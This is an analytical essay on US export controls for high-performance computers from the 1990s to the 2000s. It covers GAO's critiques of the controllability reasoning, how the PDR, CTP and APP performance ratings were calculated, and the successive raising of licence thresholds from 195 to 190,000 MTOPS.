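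For India and Pakistan, this finding helped the critics less than it might seem. It showed that computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS could do harm, but the 1995 Stanford study had called computers in that range uncontrollable. By its reasoning, a licence requirement would not have kept them from a determined weapons programme.

William Reinsch, the Commerce Department's under secretary for export administration, used the same reasoning at the Senate hearing. He acknowledged that the administration had first asked what it could control and then considered national security. Selling personal computers abroad also harmed security, he said, because people could design nuclear weapons on them, but the government could do little about it. Johnson wanted the government to consider national security first, since it would have no reason to control exports if it found no danger.

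Johnson's order fits the Stanford definition better. If controllability depends on the cost a government will tolerate, officials need some idea of the danger before calling a computer uncontrollable. They might accept the expense of tracking 2,000 machines to slow a rival's warhead programme, but not to make its weather forecasts less detailed. Reinsch's order works only for products such as personal computers, which are so common that no plausible expense would be enough to control them.

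### Controllability against foreign availability

GAO also found no empirical evidence for the claim that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The Stanford study had not calculated what it would cost to track them, and its warning signs were vague, with a range from 200 to several thousand machines. Johnson agreed with the subcommittee's chairman, Thad Cochran, that under the Stanford definition, refusing to spend any money would make high-performance computers uncontrollable. When the government raised its limits again in 1999, GAO could not assess the justification because officials had not clearly defined "uncontrollable" or "widely available", and neither term appeared in law or regulation.

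GAO preferred foreign availability, a standard that did appear in law. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, a product meets this standard if controlled countries can get it without restriction from sources outside the United States. The supply must also be large enough, and of comparable quality, to make American controls ineffective.

GAO found that, by this test, computers above 2,000 MTOPS were not available to Tier 3 countries. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad and had to follow American rules. Of three Japanese competitors, two reported no sales to Tier 3 countries and the third did not break down its figures by country. One German company had made a few such sales, and a British one had never sold outside the European Union. Japan and Germany had export controls similar to American ones. American exporters could not name any Tier 3 sales they had lost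 to a foreign supplier.

Those countries also had limited domestic production. American officials believed that China's Galaxy and Dawning computers had started at about 2,500 MTOPS, although China announced 13,000 for its latest Galaxy. They estimated India's Param at about 2,000, but India had not let them test it. An Energy Department official said that Russia had never built anything faster than 2,000 MTOPS.

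Reinsch told the Senate committee that GAO had probably found "the right answer to the wrong question". Without disputing that American companies led the market, he argued that their computers were on sale all over the world, and that a weapons programme might need only four or five of them, or perhaps ten. His staff had found websites in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel that offered many machines above 2,000 MTOPS. He also cited a newspaper report that officials of a close European ally told their exporters to ignore American rules on re-export. Foreign officials had also told GAO that they did not enforce those rules on American computers exported without a licence.

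Controllability is a better test than foreign availability of whether a threshold will work. The foreign-availability test ignores second-hand American computers, which are as useful to a weapons laboratory as new Japanese ones. But controllability also depends partly on what the United States allows. Computers became hard to track because American companies had sold thousands of them to friendly countries without needing a licence. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a US government body, told GAO that American exports of computers and parts had also helped to create foreign availability.

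Reinsch answered that the United States could regain control only by restricting sales to everyone, including its closest allies. He predicted that if controls shut American companies out of a market, Korean, Taiwanese and European competitors would enter the high end within nine to twelve months. He also argued that the Pentagon needed a healthy computer industry, which relied on exports for about half its revenue and on the military for less than a tenth of its business. His argument about the industry is plausible, but he gave no evidence that competitors would appear that quickly.

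The evidence that these computers could not be controlled was suggestive at best. Reinsch said that companies had sold thousands of computers between 1,000 and 5,000 MTOPS and a few thousand between 5,000 and 10,000, which is within the range where manufacturers expected to lose track. He added that the Stanford authors had confidential company data that they could not publish. The websites showed that dealers offered fast machines, but not that a Chinese or Russian weapons laboratory had bought one this way. GAO asked government agencies for evidence that countries of concern had illegally upgraded American computers, and they had none. This is weak reassurance, since buyers could add processors without anyone noticing.

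Reinsch also said that the market had since borne out the 1995 forecasts. The Bureau of Export Administration made the same claim when it announced the follow-up study, but it credited the earlier study with a weaker forecast, that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. The earlier study had said that machines of twice that speed were already uncontrollable in 1995, and that the uncontrollable level would reach about 7,500 MTOPS by 1997. Wide availability at 2,000 MTOPS does not confirm either figure.

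### Still viable, but much weaker

Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They concluded that controls on computer hardware were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". Many military applications existed, but few strongly satisfied all three premises: the application had to be extremely important, a country of concern had to be likely to pursue it effectively, and the lack of a computer whose export could be controlled had to delay that country severely.

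The premises must all hold for the same application, which is a harder test than finding separate support for each. Processing signals from the most elaborate towed sonar needed far more computing power than any uncontrollable machine could supply, but a rival also had to be able to build the sonar. A first nuclear weapon was important enough and within reach of several countries, but designing one did not require a fast computer. The best remaining candidate was probably the simulation of advanced warheads by a state with test data, above all China. The 1995 study estimated that blast simulation needed 10,000 to 15,000 MTOPS and predicted that uncontrollable machines would pass that level by the end of the decade.

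The follow-up also discussed judging each computer by the highest speed it could reach with added processors, whatever its configuration when it left the factory. According to GAO, the authors thought this would remove the concern about buyers secretly upgrading their machines. GAO recommended that the government consider this option, along with physical changes to computers bound for Tier 3 that would block upgrades. Neither measure would stop a buyer from linking many slower computers together, a possibility that later led GAO to call controls on individual machines ineffective.

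## How computer speed was measured for the law

The bounds in the Stanford study were all in MTOPS, so a threshold chosen by its method could be no more accurate than that unit. Governments have rated computers by three formulas: the processing data rate (PDR) until 1991, composite theoretical performance (CTP), stated in MTOPS, until 2006, and adjusted peak performance (APP) since then. All three calculate a computer's maximum performance from its design, without running a program on it.

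### A number from the data sheet

An exporter has to know before shipping whether a sale needs a licence, and a government auditor who checks the sale later has to reach the same answer. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), a rating system for export control must therefore be easy to complete, be independent of software, be open to government audit and give a single number for each computer. A calculation from the clock speed and the number of arithmetic units can meet these requirements, even for a computer that nobody has built yet. If a manufacturer advertises that several processors work simultaneously, the rules require the calculation to assume that they do.

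The result, however, does not describe a computer's speed on any real job. A slide on Netlib's *Theoretical Peak Performance* page defines the theoretical peak as the "speed that the vendor is guaranteed never to exceed". In real programs, processors spend much of their time waiting for data, and the resulting loss of speed varies between designs.

The November 1994 TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest computers includes a KSR1 with 128 processors and a Silicon Graphics Power Challenge with 14. The KSR1 had a theoretical peak of 5.12 billion operations per second, 22 percent above the Power Challenge's 4.20 billion. On the ranking's standard test, the KSR1 reached 3.38 billion and the Power Challenge 3.30 billion, a difference of 2 percent.

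### Counting bits: the PDR

To calculate a processor's PDR, officials took a weighted average of the bits in an instruction and the bits in the number it operated on, then divided by the time the operation took. They did this once for whole numbers and once for floating-point numbers, whose movable decimal point lets them represent very large and very small values. The higher result was the processor's rating.

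Lawrence (1989), in *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"*, reviewed these rules for the Commerce Department and found them hard to apply to the computers of the day. For instance, it was unclear whether the small stores inside a processor counted as part of its main memory. A draft Defense Department handbook gave worked examples, but some of its interpretations were inconsistent. In one example, an equally reasonable reading would have cut the time for an operation by 25 percent, raising the rate by a third.

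The rules for machines with several processors could give perverse results. If the processors shared a memory, officials counted the fastest in full and the others at 75 percent. If each had its own memory, officials rated each one separately and never added the ratings together. Lawrence compared two machines under the limits then in force for China. Those limits allowed either 155 million bits per second with 72 million bits of memory, or 100 million bits per second with 134.5 million bits of memory.

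The first machine had 16 processors, each rated at 88 million bits per second and each with 8 million bits of its own memory. Its official rate was 88 million and its total memory 128 million, so it met the second limit. The second machine had only two of the same processors, sharing 80 million bits of memory. Its official rate was 88 + 0.75 × 88 = 154 million, which was too fast for the second limit, and it had too much memory for the first. The exporter could get a licence for the 16-processor machine but not for the far weaker two-processor machine.

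### Counting operations: CTP

CTP counted arithmetic operations instead of bits. The European Union's version of the shared control list, *Council Regulation (EC) No 1334/2000* (2000), still contained the full method in April 2006. It begins with the "computing element", typically one arithmetic unit inside a processor, and has three steps:

1. Find the element's rate, R, in operations per microsecond, which is the same as millions per second. For a floating-point unit this is one divided by the time in microseconds that it needs for an addition or a multiplication, whichever is faster. A unit that does both in one clock cycle counts as two elements.
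2. Adjust for word length, the number of bits in the numbers (WL). Multiply R by L = 1/3 + WL/96, which equals 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers. The product is the element's theoretical performance, TP.
3. Add the elements together, fastest first: CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ. Each C is a discount, because processors that work together lose time coordinating.

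For elements that share memory, every C is 0.75. For elements with separate memories, C is 0.75 up to the 32nd element, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 after that, though a slow connection can reduce these values.

A hypothetical one-gigahertz processor has a clock cycle of 0.001 microseconds. In each cycle it completes one addition and one multiplication of 64-bit floating-point numbers, so it counts as two elements. Each element has R = 1/0.001 = 1,000 and L = 1, which makes its TP 1,000 MTOPS. The two elements share memory, so the processor's CTP is 1,000 + 0.75 × 1,000 = 1,750 MTOPS.

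A machine with four of these processors and one shared memory has eight elements. Its CTP is 1,000 + 7 × 0.75 × 1,000 = 6,250 MTOPS.

The rating changes if the processors have separate memories. When specially designed hardware links them, the exporter rates each processor at 1,750 MTOPS and combines the four as 1,750 + 3 × 0.75 × 1,750, or about 5,690 MTOPS. When an ordinary local network links them, the exporter does not add them, and the rating remains 1,750. The law therefore treated a group of processors as one computer only if they shared memory or worked together through special hardware.

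The discount for extra processors made little difference to the ratings of computers with a few chips. GAO reported in 2000 that a new chip would rate 6,100 MTOPS and a computer with four of them about 24,000, nearly four times as much. This is probably because each chip contained several arithmetic units, and the formula had already discounted all but one of them.

### What was wrong with MTOPS

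In December 1997 the Defense Department brought together officials, manufacturers and academics to judge whether MTOPS still worked as a measure of computer speed. They found that designs had become varied enough for a computer's actual performance to differ from its rating by a factor of two, and they expected larger gaps soon. They still considered the measure effective for a single computing element but suggested modest refinements for machines with many elements. They also recommended reviewing the measure every two years.

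An error of that size was serious for anyone setting a threshold by the Stanford method. In 1995 the defensible range ran from about 4,200 to 7,000 MTOPS, so its top was less than twice its bottom. Two computers rated at opposite ends of the range could have been equally useful to a weapons laboratory.

By 2000, government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS needed replacing. They told GAO that the rating depended too heavily on a processor's clock speed. It left out how long the processor took to fetch data from memory, how fast the internal wiring (the bus) carried data between components, and how well the processors were connected to one another.

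These omissions matter in a calculation such as the airflow around a wing, where the processor needs figures for each cube of air and its neighbours before it can calculate anything. If the memory supplies these figures half as fast as the processor could use them, the processor is idle about half the time, but its MTOPS rating stays the same.

CTP included a factor for the connections between processors with separate memories, but it had stopped being useful. Any connection of 20 million bytes per second or more received full credit, so a link a hundred times faster got no more. The factor also did not apply to the first dozen elements if each was rated above 50 MTOPS.

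CTP also overrated processors that could handle several short numbers at once. By the early 2000s, cheap processors had instructions that did this for sound and video, and exporters had to use whichever word length gave the highest rating. Suppose the hypothetical processor could do two 32-bit operations in place of each 64-bit one. Its rate would double, the word-length adjustment would cut the doubled rate by a third, and its CTP would rise from 1,750 to about 2,330 MTOPS, but it would be no faster at the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific work requires. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), counting such operations overstated the scientific capability of these computers by as much as a factor of two.

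The bureau also thought CTP arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers compared with groups of ordinary processors. Together these errors made mass-market machines look too much like the specialised ones the government most wanted to control. CTP had also lost much of the simplicity that had justified using a theoretical figure. The calculation had become so complicated that it sometimes required confidential details of a computer's design, and even then experts could disagree about the answer.

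### Why not time a real program?

A benchmark, which times a computer on a standard program, captures the combined effects of memory, wiring and connections. The Commerce Department had considered using benchmarks before it adopted CTP. In June 1988 it sponsored *Benchmarks to Supplant Export "FPDR" Calculations* (Bailey, Brooks and colleagues, 1988), a report by specialists from NASA, the national laboratories and the government's standards bureau.

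The idea came up again in May 2000, when a committee of industry and government experts that advised the department studied Linpack, a program that times how fast a computer solves a large set of linear equations. The TOP500 ranking is based on Linpack. The committee called it an accepted industry standard, recommended further study, and thought the test might become more relevant for computers of around 100,000 MTOPS.

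The committee also noted that the same computer gives different benchmark results under different operating systems, so an exporter who did not know which system the customer would use could not know the right figure. According to the Commerce Department's guide to APP, careful tuning and better compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, can in some cases double an application's speed. A benchmark could therefore be wrong by as much as MTOPS was.

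Industry representatives told GAO that manufacturers would never agree on which benchmarks to use, and that designers could get around any test once they knew what it was. A manufacturer normally tunes its computer to get the highest possible score. One that wanted to avoid needing a licence would benefit from a low score, and an official could hardly prove that its engineers had not tried hard enough.

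Someone also has to run the test on the complete machine. The 1994 TOP500 ranking lists the same measured speed for a KSR1 with 256 processors as for one with 128, although the larger machine's peak speed was twice as high. The larger machine's entry probably reuses the smaller one's result.

Some experts proposed using the TOP500 ranking, for example by requiring a licence for any computer fast enough to make the list. The threshold would then have followed the technology without sudden jumps caused by one or two new chips, but it would still have depended on a benchmark. The advisory committee also considered counting processors. This would have been easier than calculating MTOPS but no more accurate, and the industry had no agreed definition of a processor.

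### Weighting the peak: APP

APP, which replaced CTP, is still a theoretical calculation, but officials used benchmark results to choose its weights. The Defense and Energy departments assessed the government's computing needs and benchmark tests in 2004. The United States and Japan proposed the new formula in 2005, and Wassenaar's members adopted it that December. It took effect in US rules on 24 April 2006.

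APP counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. The exporter multiplies the number of such operations that each processor can complete per cycle by its clock frequency, which gives the rate R in trillions of operations per second. The exporter then multiplies R by a weight, W, and adds up the processors:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) multiplies each processor's speed, R, by a weight of 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other, and adds the results. The unit is the Weighted TeraFLOPS (WT). A hypothetical non-vector processor that does two operations per cycle at one gigahertz has an R of 0.002 trillion operations per second, so its APP is 0.3 × 0.002 = 0.0006 WT. A machine with four of these processors has an APP of 0.0024 WT.

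| How the four processors are linked | CTP (MTOPS) | APP (WT) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | 6,250 | 0.0024 |
| Separate memories, special hardware | about 5,690 | 0.0024 |
| Ordinary local network | 1,750 | 0.0006 |

The weights reflect how much of its theoretical peak each kind of processor achieved on important applications. A processor in the Cray X1E, a vector supercomputer, had about three and a half times the peak performance of a 2.6-gigahertz AMD Opteron, a mass-market chip. After weighting, the Cray processor's APP was more than ten times as high, at 0.0163 WT against 0.00156.

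Two weights reflect little of the variety among computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the 0.3 weight a rough approximation and acknowledged that efficiency varied widely. A vector processor must have at least two vector units and eight vector registers, each able to store a row of at least 64 numbers. A chip that just misses this definition gets a third of the rating it would otherwise get. APP also leaves out memory speed and the quality of connections, as CTP mostly did, except as far as the weights reflect them on average.

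The definition of a single computer hardly changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters to rate a cluster linked by an industry-standard network, such as Ethernet or InfiniBand, by the speed of its fastest machine. If the machines were linked by a manufacturer's own high-performance network, exporters had to add their speeds together. Exporters rated a computer at its speed when shipped, even if the manufacturer could later unlock more for a fee, and left out processors reserved as spares.

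The bureau's worked examples show how much a computer's rating depends on its network. A Cray XT3 with 1,024 Opterons on Cray's own network is rated at about 1.6 WT. A cluster of 256 four-processor servers linked by Ethernet, with processors of the same speed, has the same theoretical peak but is rated at 0.00624 WT. Adding more servers would not change that rating.

### Thresholds in the new unit

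President George W. Bush told Congress in the *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006) that the new limit for Tier 3 countries would be 0.75 WT, replacing 190,000 MTOPS. No fixed factor converts MTOPS to WT, because the two units count different operations and weight them differently. Reaching 0.75 WT took 481 of the Opterons but only 47 of the Cray X1E's processors.

The agencies said they had chosen the level by considering their own benchmarks and purchases, which computers they could control, and what Tier 3 countries could already achieve, as shown by Chinese clusters on the TOP500 list. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president's report to Congress did not fully address foreign availability, military uses or the effect on national security, all of which the law required it to cover.

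Officials converted some lower limits by finding a chip with the right MTOPS rating and calculating its APP. An anti-terrorism limit of 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386 processor, became 0.00001 WT. Wassenaar's members relied on manufacturers' forecasts to set the limit for software and know-how used to develop or produce computers. They chose 0.04 WT, just above the 0.0384 WT of a chip expected to be in production by the end of 2007.

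The EU's list of April 2006 used APP for computers but still applied a limit of 530 MTOPS to technology for making microprocessors.

The APP limit for complete computers has risen repeatedly since then, reaching 70 WT by the early 2020s, more than ninety times its original level. AI programs mostly use numbers shorter than 64 bits, and APP does not count arithmetic on these, so the limits on AI chips since 2023 have used a separate measure, total processing performance (TPP).

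## How the limits rose from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

Until February 1994, American export rules treated any computer of 195 MTOPS or more as a supercomputer. By March 2002, a company could ship a 190,000-MTOPS machine to an ordinary customer in China without a licence. GAO counted seven presidential revisions in this period, which together raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold. Most came after mid-1999, when officials were setting limits by forecasting which computers would soon be on general sale.

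### Each change and its dates

| Announced | In force | Countries and buyers | Old and new level (MTOPS) | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 24 February 1994 | All except Japan (definition of a supercomputer) | 195 to 1,500 | Agreement with Japan |
| 6 October 1995 | 22 January 1996 | Tier 1 | 1,500 or less to no limit | Advances in commercial computers |
| 6 October 1995 | 22 January 1996 | Tier 2 | 1,500 or less to 10,000 | Advances in commercial computers |
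| 6 October 1995 | 22 January 1996 | Tier 3 | 1,500 or less to 7,000 (civilian) and 2,000 (military) | 7,000 widely available within two years |
| 1 July 1999 | 3 August 1999 | Tier 2 | 10,000 to 20,000 | Rapid technical change |
| 1 July 1999 | 3 August 1999 | Tier 3, civilian | 7,000 to 12,300 | Eight-processor computers expected in mid-2000 |
| 1 July 1999 | 23 January 2000 | Tier 3, military | 2,000 to 6,500 | Computers up to 6,500 too common to control |
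| February 2000 | Early 2000 | Tier 2 | 20,000 to 33,000 | Continuing technical advances |
| February 2000 | Early 2000 | Tier 3, civilian | 12,300 to 20,000 | Continuing technical advances |
| February 2000 | 14 August 2000 | Tier 3, military | 6,500 to 12,500 | Continuing technical advances |
| 3 August 2000 | 13 October 2000 | Tier 2 | 33,000 to 45,000 | Continuing technical advances |
| 3 August 2000 | 13 October 2000 | Tier 3, all buyers | 20,000 (civilian) and 12,500 (military) to 28,000 | Eight-processor computers expected in early 2001 |
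| 10 January 2001 | 19 January 2001 | Tier 2, merged into Tier 1 | 45,000 to no limit | Rapid technical advances |
| 10 January 2001 | 19 January 2001 | Tier 3 | 28,000 to 85,000 | Rapid technical advances |
| 2 January 2002 | 3 March 2002 | Tier 3 | 85,000 to 190,000 | 32-processor servers expected in early 2002 |
| December 2002 (Wassenaar) | 10 December 2003 | General US control list | 28,000 to 190,000 | Matching the Wassenaar list |

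After a new limit was announced, exporters had to wait for the Commerce Department to amend its regulations before they could ship faster computers. Some accounts confuse the date of the announcement with the date of the amendment. GAO, relying on a letter from the president, wrote that the 28,000-MTOPS limit took effect immediately in August 2000, but the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) gives the effective date as 13 October.

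Changes to the notification level for Tier 3 sales took effect on a third set of dates, because the 1997 law that required advance notice of those sales let the president raise the level only after reporting to Congress and waiting, at first for 180 days and later for 60. Wagner's *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations* gives 26 February 2001 as the start of the 85,000-MTOPS limit. According to the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, that limit applied from 19 January, and only the notification level changed on 26 February, to 28,000 MTOPS.

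The last two increases also changed different rules. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002) raised the Tier 3 limit to 190,000 through a licence exception, while the limit on the general control list stayed at 28,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) raised the limit on the list. The speed limit for China and Russia did not change in 2003, but exporters no longer needed the exception to ship computers below it.

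### From one definition to four tiers

The Clinton administration wanted to define a supercomputer as a machine of at least 2,000 MTOPS. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), the United States had agreed on 1,500 with its partner in the supercomputer arrangement but was still seeking the higher figure.

For many countries, however, the licence requirement began well below the level that defined a supercomputer. Under the 1994 rule, exporters needed a licence above 1,000 MTOPS for many friendly countries, above 500 for countries on a nuclear non-proliferation list, and above 260 for China. By 2002, the limit for China had risen about 730-fold from 260.

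The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) removed the word "supercomputer" from the rules and sorted every country into one of four tiers:

- Tier 1: most of Western Europe, Turkey, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia and New Zealand. Exporters needed no licence at any speed.
- Tier 2: most of Latin America and Africa, much of Asia, and several Central European countries, including Poland and Hungary. Exporters needed a licence above 10,000 MTOPS.
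- Tier 3: fifty countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and Vietnam. The limit depended on whether the buyer and purpose were civilian.
- Tier 4: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. The government essentially prohibited sales of fast computers to these countries.

Exporters had to keep a record of the customer and intended use for every computer rated at 2,000 MTOPS or more, even when they needed no licence.

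In 1996 the limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in Tier 3 and 10,000 MTOPS for all buyers in Tier 2. The bureau said it chose these figures because it expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to become widely available within two years and had found that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more had many strategic uses. When the administration doubled the Tier 2 limit to 20,000 MTOPS in 1999, it cited the pace of technical change and did not claim that the strategic uses now began at that level.

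Moving a country to another tier could matter more than raising a limit. In 1999 the administration moved Brazil, Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic into Tier 1, so exporters could sell them computers of any speed. China and Russia stayed in Tier 3 throughout, and the Tier 4 limit was still 6 MTOPS in 2002.

### Turning a sales forecast into a limit

From 1999, officials generally asked manufacturers which processors would soon be in mass production and calculated the rating of a common server containing several of them. They then set the limit slightly above that rating, reasoning that nobody could keep track of computers sold in such numbers. They looked about a year ahead in 1999 and about six months ahead in 2000.

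Intel expected to sell a Pentium III Xeon processor rated at 1,750 MTOPS by July 2000. GAO obtained the manufacturer's estimates that servers using it would reach 6,250 MTOPS with four processors and 12,251 with eight. The July 1999 announcement set the Tier 3 limits at 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers and 12,300 for civilian ones.

The limits thus let civilian buyers have eight-processor machines without a licence, but military buyers only four-processor ones. Officials kept the licence requirement on eight-processor machines for military buyers because they thought these machines were harder to obtain, upgrade or assemble. They removed the distinction between civilian and military buyers in October 2000, because better processors, circuit boards and operating systems were on sale worldwide. Buyers connected with nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programmes still needed a licence.

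In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Manufacturers expected eight-processor computers running at 26,000 MTOPS, or about 3,250 per processor, to be widely available in early 2001. The administration set the Tier 3 limit at 28,000 MTOPS, about 8 percent above the performance of those computers.

The limit depended heavily on how many processors officials expected a common server to have. Manufacturers planned to release the 6,100-MTOPS processor that autumn, and a computer with eight of them would have been rated at roughly 48,000 MTOPS, well above the new limit. In December 2001, the Bush administration assumed a server with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, which would approach 190,000 MTOPS. That is about 5,900 per processor, no faster than the processor forecast in August 2000. The limit rose almost sevenfold between the two decisions mainly because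 officials were counting more processors.

The limits also rose relative to the speed of desktop computers. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*, a Pentium III desktop ran at about 1,300 MTOPS in July 1999, so the new civilian limit for Tier 3 was about nine times as high. In January 2001, Wagner put the fastest Pentium III at about 2,630 MTOPS, and the new limit of 85,000 was 32 times that.

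By October 1999, some desktop processors exceeded the 2,000-MTOPS limit for military buyers in Tier 3, which stayed in force until January 2000. A single AMD Athlon was rated at 2,130 MTOPS and a Motorola G4 at 2,469.

### The arguments over raising them

Computer companies lobbied for months before the July 1999 announcement. They argued that foreign manufacturers could exceed the American limits by putting several processors in one machine. Senate Majority Leader Trent Lott and other Republicans wrote to President Clinton on their behalf, and presidential candidate George W. Bush also supported them. So did Representative Christopher Cox, even though the Cox Report had alleged weeks earlier that China had exploited the 1996 relaxation to advance its nuclear weapons programme.

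White House Chief of Staff John Podesta wanted the limits to follow the market more directly. He said it was impossible in practice to control microprocessors that sold by the hundreds of thousands each month. By January 2001, the outgoing administration had said it preferred to remove most controls on computer hardware. Colin Powell, the incoming secretary of state, told senators that fast computers were "all over the world" and that other countries would sell them if the United States did not.

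Sales figures gave limited support to the industry's case. Only 6 percent of American high-performance computer exports went to Tier 3 between January 1996 and September 1997. GAO concluded in 1999 that the administration had not shown that licensing was a significant burden. In 2001, Commerce received 16 applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15 of them, including six for China. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no computers in that range to China, Russia or India that year, according to the Defense Department.

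Industry representatives, however, told Defense officials that China was the long-term market and that foreign competitors would capture it if the limit stayed where it was. Officials were also approving almost all exports of these computers, which weakened the argument for licensing. If the government raised the limit, it would mainly lose the chance to examine each buyer and attach conditions to the sale.

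Critics worried that faster computers would help weapons programmes. In April 2001, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency concluded that a higher-performance computer could shorten the time from a weapon's design to its full-scale test. It judged that machines with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese designers examine likely gaps in their programme. The Defense Intelligence Agency added that weapons programmes could use computers to replace some factory work and live tests, which would make the programmes harder to monitor.

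These findings supported an objection to all the increases, not just the last. The limit for civilian buyers in China had exceeded 10,000 MTOPS since August 1999. A civilian limit would not have authorised a sale to a known weapons laboratory, but it let exporters sell the machines to other customers without the government reviewing each sale.

### Congress asks for written reasons

Congress responded to the 1996 relaxation by requiring the president to justify later increases in writing. Under the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, each report had to cover three matters:

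1. The extent to which computers between the old and new levels were available from other countries.
2. All the potential military uses of computers at the new level.
3. The effect of those uses on American national security.

GAO judged that the first report, in July 1999, met the first two requirements but not the third. Officials had identified military uses, including submarine detection, aircraft design and radar, but had not assessed what would happen if rivals used faster machines for these purposes. Instead, they wrote about the American military's dependence on a strong computer industry.

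The Commerce and Defense departments replied that this did answer the question. They argued that computers of every speed had military uses, so the most serious security issue was whether American companies stayed ahead. GAO accepted that economic strength mattered to security but pointed out that the law required an assessment of other countries' military uses.

GAO also questioned whether eight-processor computers were too common to control. The Defense Department said manufacturers would produce four- and eight-processor systems in the millions, but an industry study the department had used put sales for 2000 at about 550,000 four-processor systems and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor ones. Defense had exaggerated, but manufacturers had told the Stanford researchers that tracking became difficult at several thousand machines, and even 200,000 was far more than that. A better reason for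 doubt came from three large sellers, which told GAO that customers had to return to the company for modifications before adding a Pentium III to these computers.

In December 2000, GAO found both of that year's reports inadequate. The August report mentioned 22 military applications, while the 1998 Stanford study listed 172 that users had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which wrote the August report's section on these applications, drew on three of the study's ten categories. Its officials said they lacked the resources to do their own review.

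The gap between 22 and 172 shows that the administration did not follow the law's instruction to address all uses. It is weaker evidence that the new limit was dangerous, because many of the 172 applications ran on computers that were already exempt from licensing. Only 47 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range the change opened to civilian buyers. According to the study, an application run on a fast computer might also work on a slower one.

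Defense disputed this finding, saying the examples in the reports were meant to illustrate that military uses of fast computers were "almost ubiquitous". Commerce and Defense largely accepted GAO's other main finding, that buyers could get around the limits by linking smaller machines together. They rejected its proposal for an expert panel, saying they were already studying the problem. When GAO asked for documents about that work, neither department supplied any.

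### The Itanium forecast

In its report of 28 December 2001 on the increase to 190,000 MTOPS, the Bush administration named ten companies that it said would make 32-processor Itanium servers widely available by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten and found in May 2002 that only Unisys was producing one. The others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to, and some cited a lack of software and customers. A market research firm had recorded no shipments of such servers in the first quarter of 2002.

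The forecast had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the higher limit through a coalition of companies in August 2001. Commerce did no formal study of foreign availability. Officials said this was because industry had made its case informally, and senior officials also told GAO that the department lacked the resources for such studies. Commerce had been more sceptical of makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, rejecting their similar claims even when they offered proof of foreign sales.

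Commerce replied that it had reviewed the controls thoroughly and consulted other agencies and Wassenaar partners. It conceded that the market might not have developed as quickly as expected, but argued that Itanium processors and equipment for linking computers still made high performance widely available. The State Department agreed that the report had gaps but defended its conclusion. It said weapons designers could do most of their work on uncontrolled computers, although it might take slightly longer. Defense did not address the findings. It said it was conducting a study, but its officials had told GAO that the study had no deadline or formal terms of reference.

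Computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the Defense Department's computing requirements, and the departments also disagreed with GAO about what this meant. GAO thought it made it more necessary to assess the security effects. The State Department complained that GAO had not considered the implications for any continuing controls. The figure cannot settle the disagreement because it does not show how many requirements fell between 85,000 and 190,000 MTOPS or how important the remaining 2 percent were.

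Raising the limit early also caused trouble with allies. The other Wassenaar members' threshold was still 28,000 MTOPS, and some complained that the United States had acted alone. Commerce answered that the American control list was also still at 28,000 and that only the licence exception had changed. GAO replied that the effect was the same, since exporters could ship without a licence. Most members wanted to stop controlling computers altogether, but the United States had urged them to adopt 190,000 instead, and they did so in December 2002.

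### Can a limit that follows the market protect security?

In *High Performance Computers* (2002), the Commerce Department said the limit should be just above the performance that is so widely available that buyers who pose a security risk can already get it from non-American sources. In practice, officials applied a looser test. They relied on forecasts for American processors, and in 2002 they raised the limit before the servers affected were on general sale anywhere.

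Sandia National Laboratory had described a stricter way to tie the limit to the market. Every six months, the secretary of commerce would determine which American processors had entered mass production in the previous 180 days, and the limit would be a multiple of one processor's speed. A company would have to sell perhaps 100 or 500 units of a computer model in the United States, and possibly in Tier 1, before exporting it freely to other countries. The 32-processor Itanium server would have failed that test in early 2002.

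An American official told GAO that an index based on sales was flawed because it did not reflect national security interests. The Defense Department had raised a similar concern in 1999, when Deputy Secretary John Hamre said it had refused to accept automatic indexing. By 2002, Defense officials acknowledged that the 190,000 MTOPS limit was based on the market and what the administration believed it could control, not on the military applications the computers could run.

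The objection is strongest for problems that need a fixed amount of computing. If 10,000 MTOPS is enough to examine a gap in a warhead programme, raising the limit above that level permanently ends the protection. A market-based limit can still keep rivals behind in work where extra speed always helps, such as running more design studies in the same time. Sandia's method would delay rivals until a computer had sold in quantity, while a limit based on a forecast might not delay them at all.

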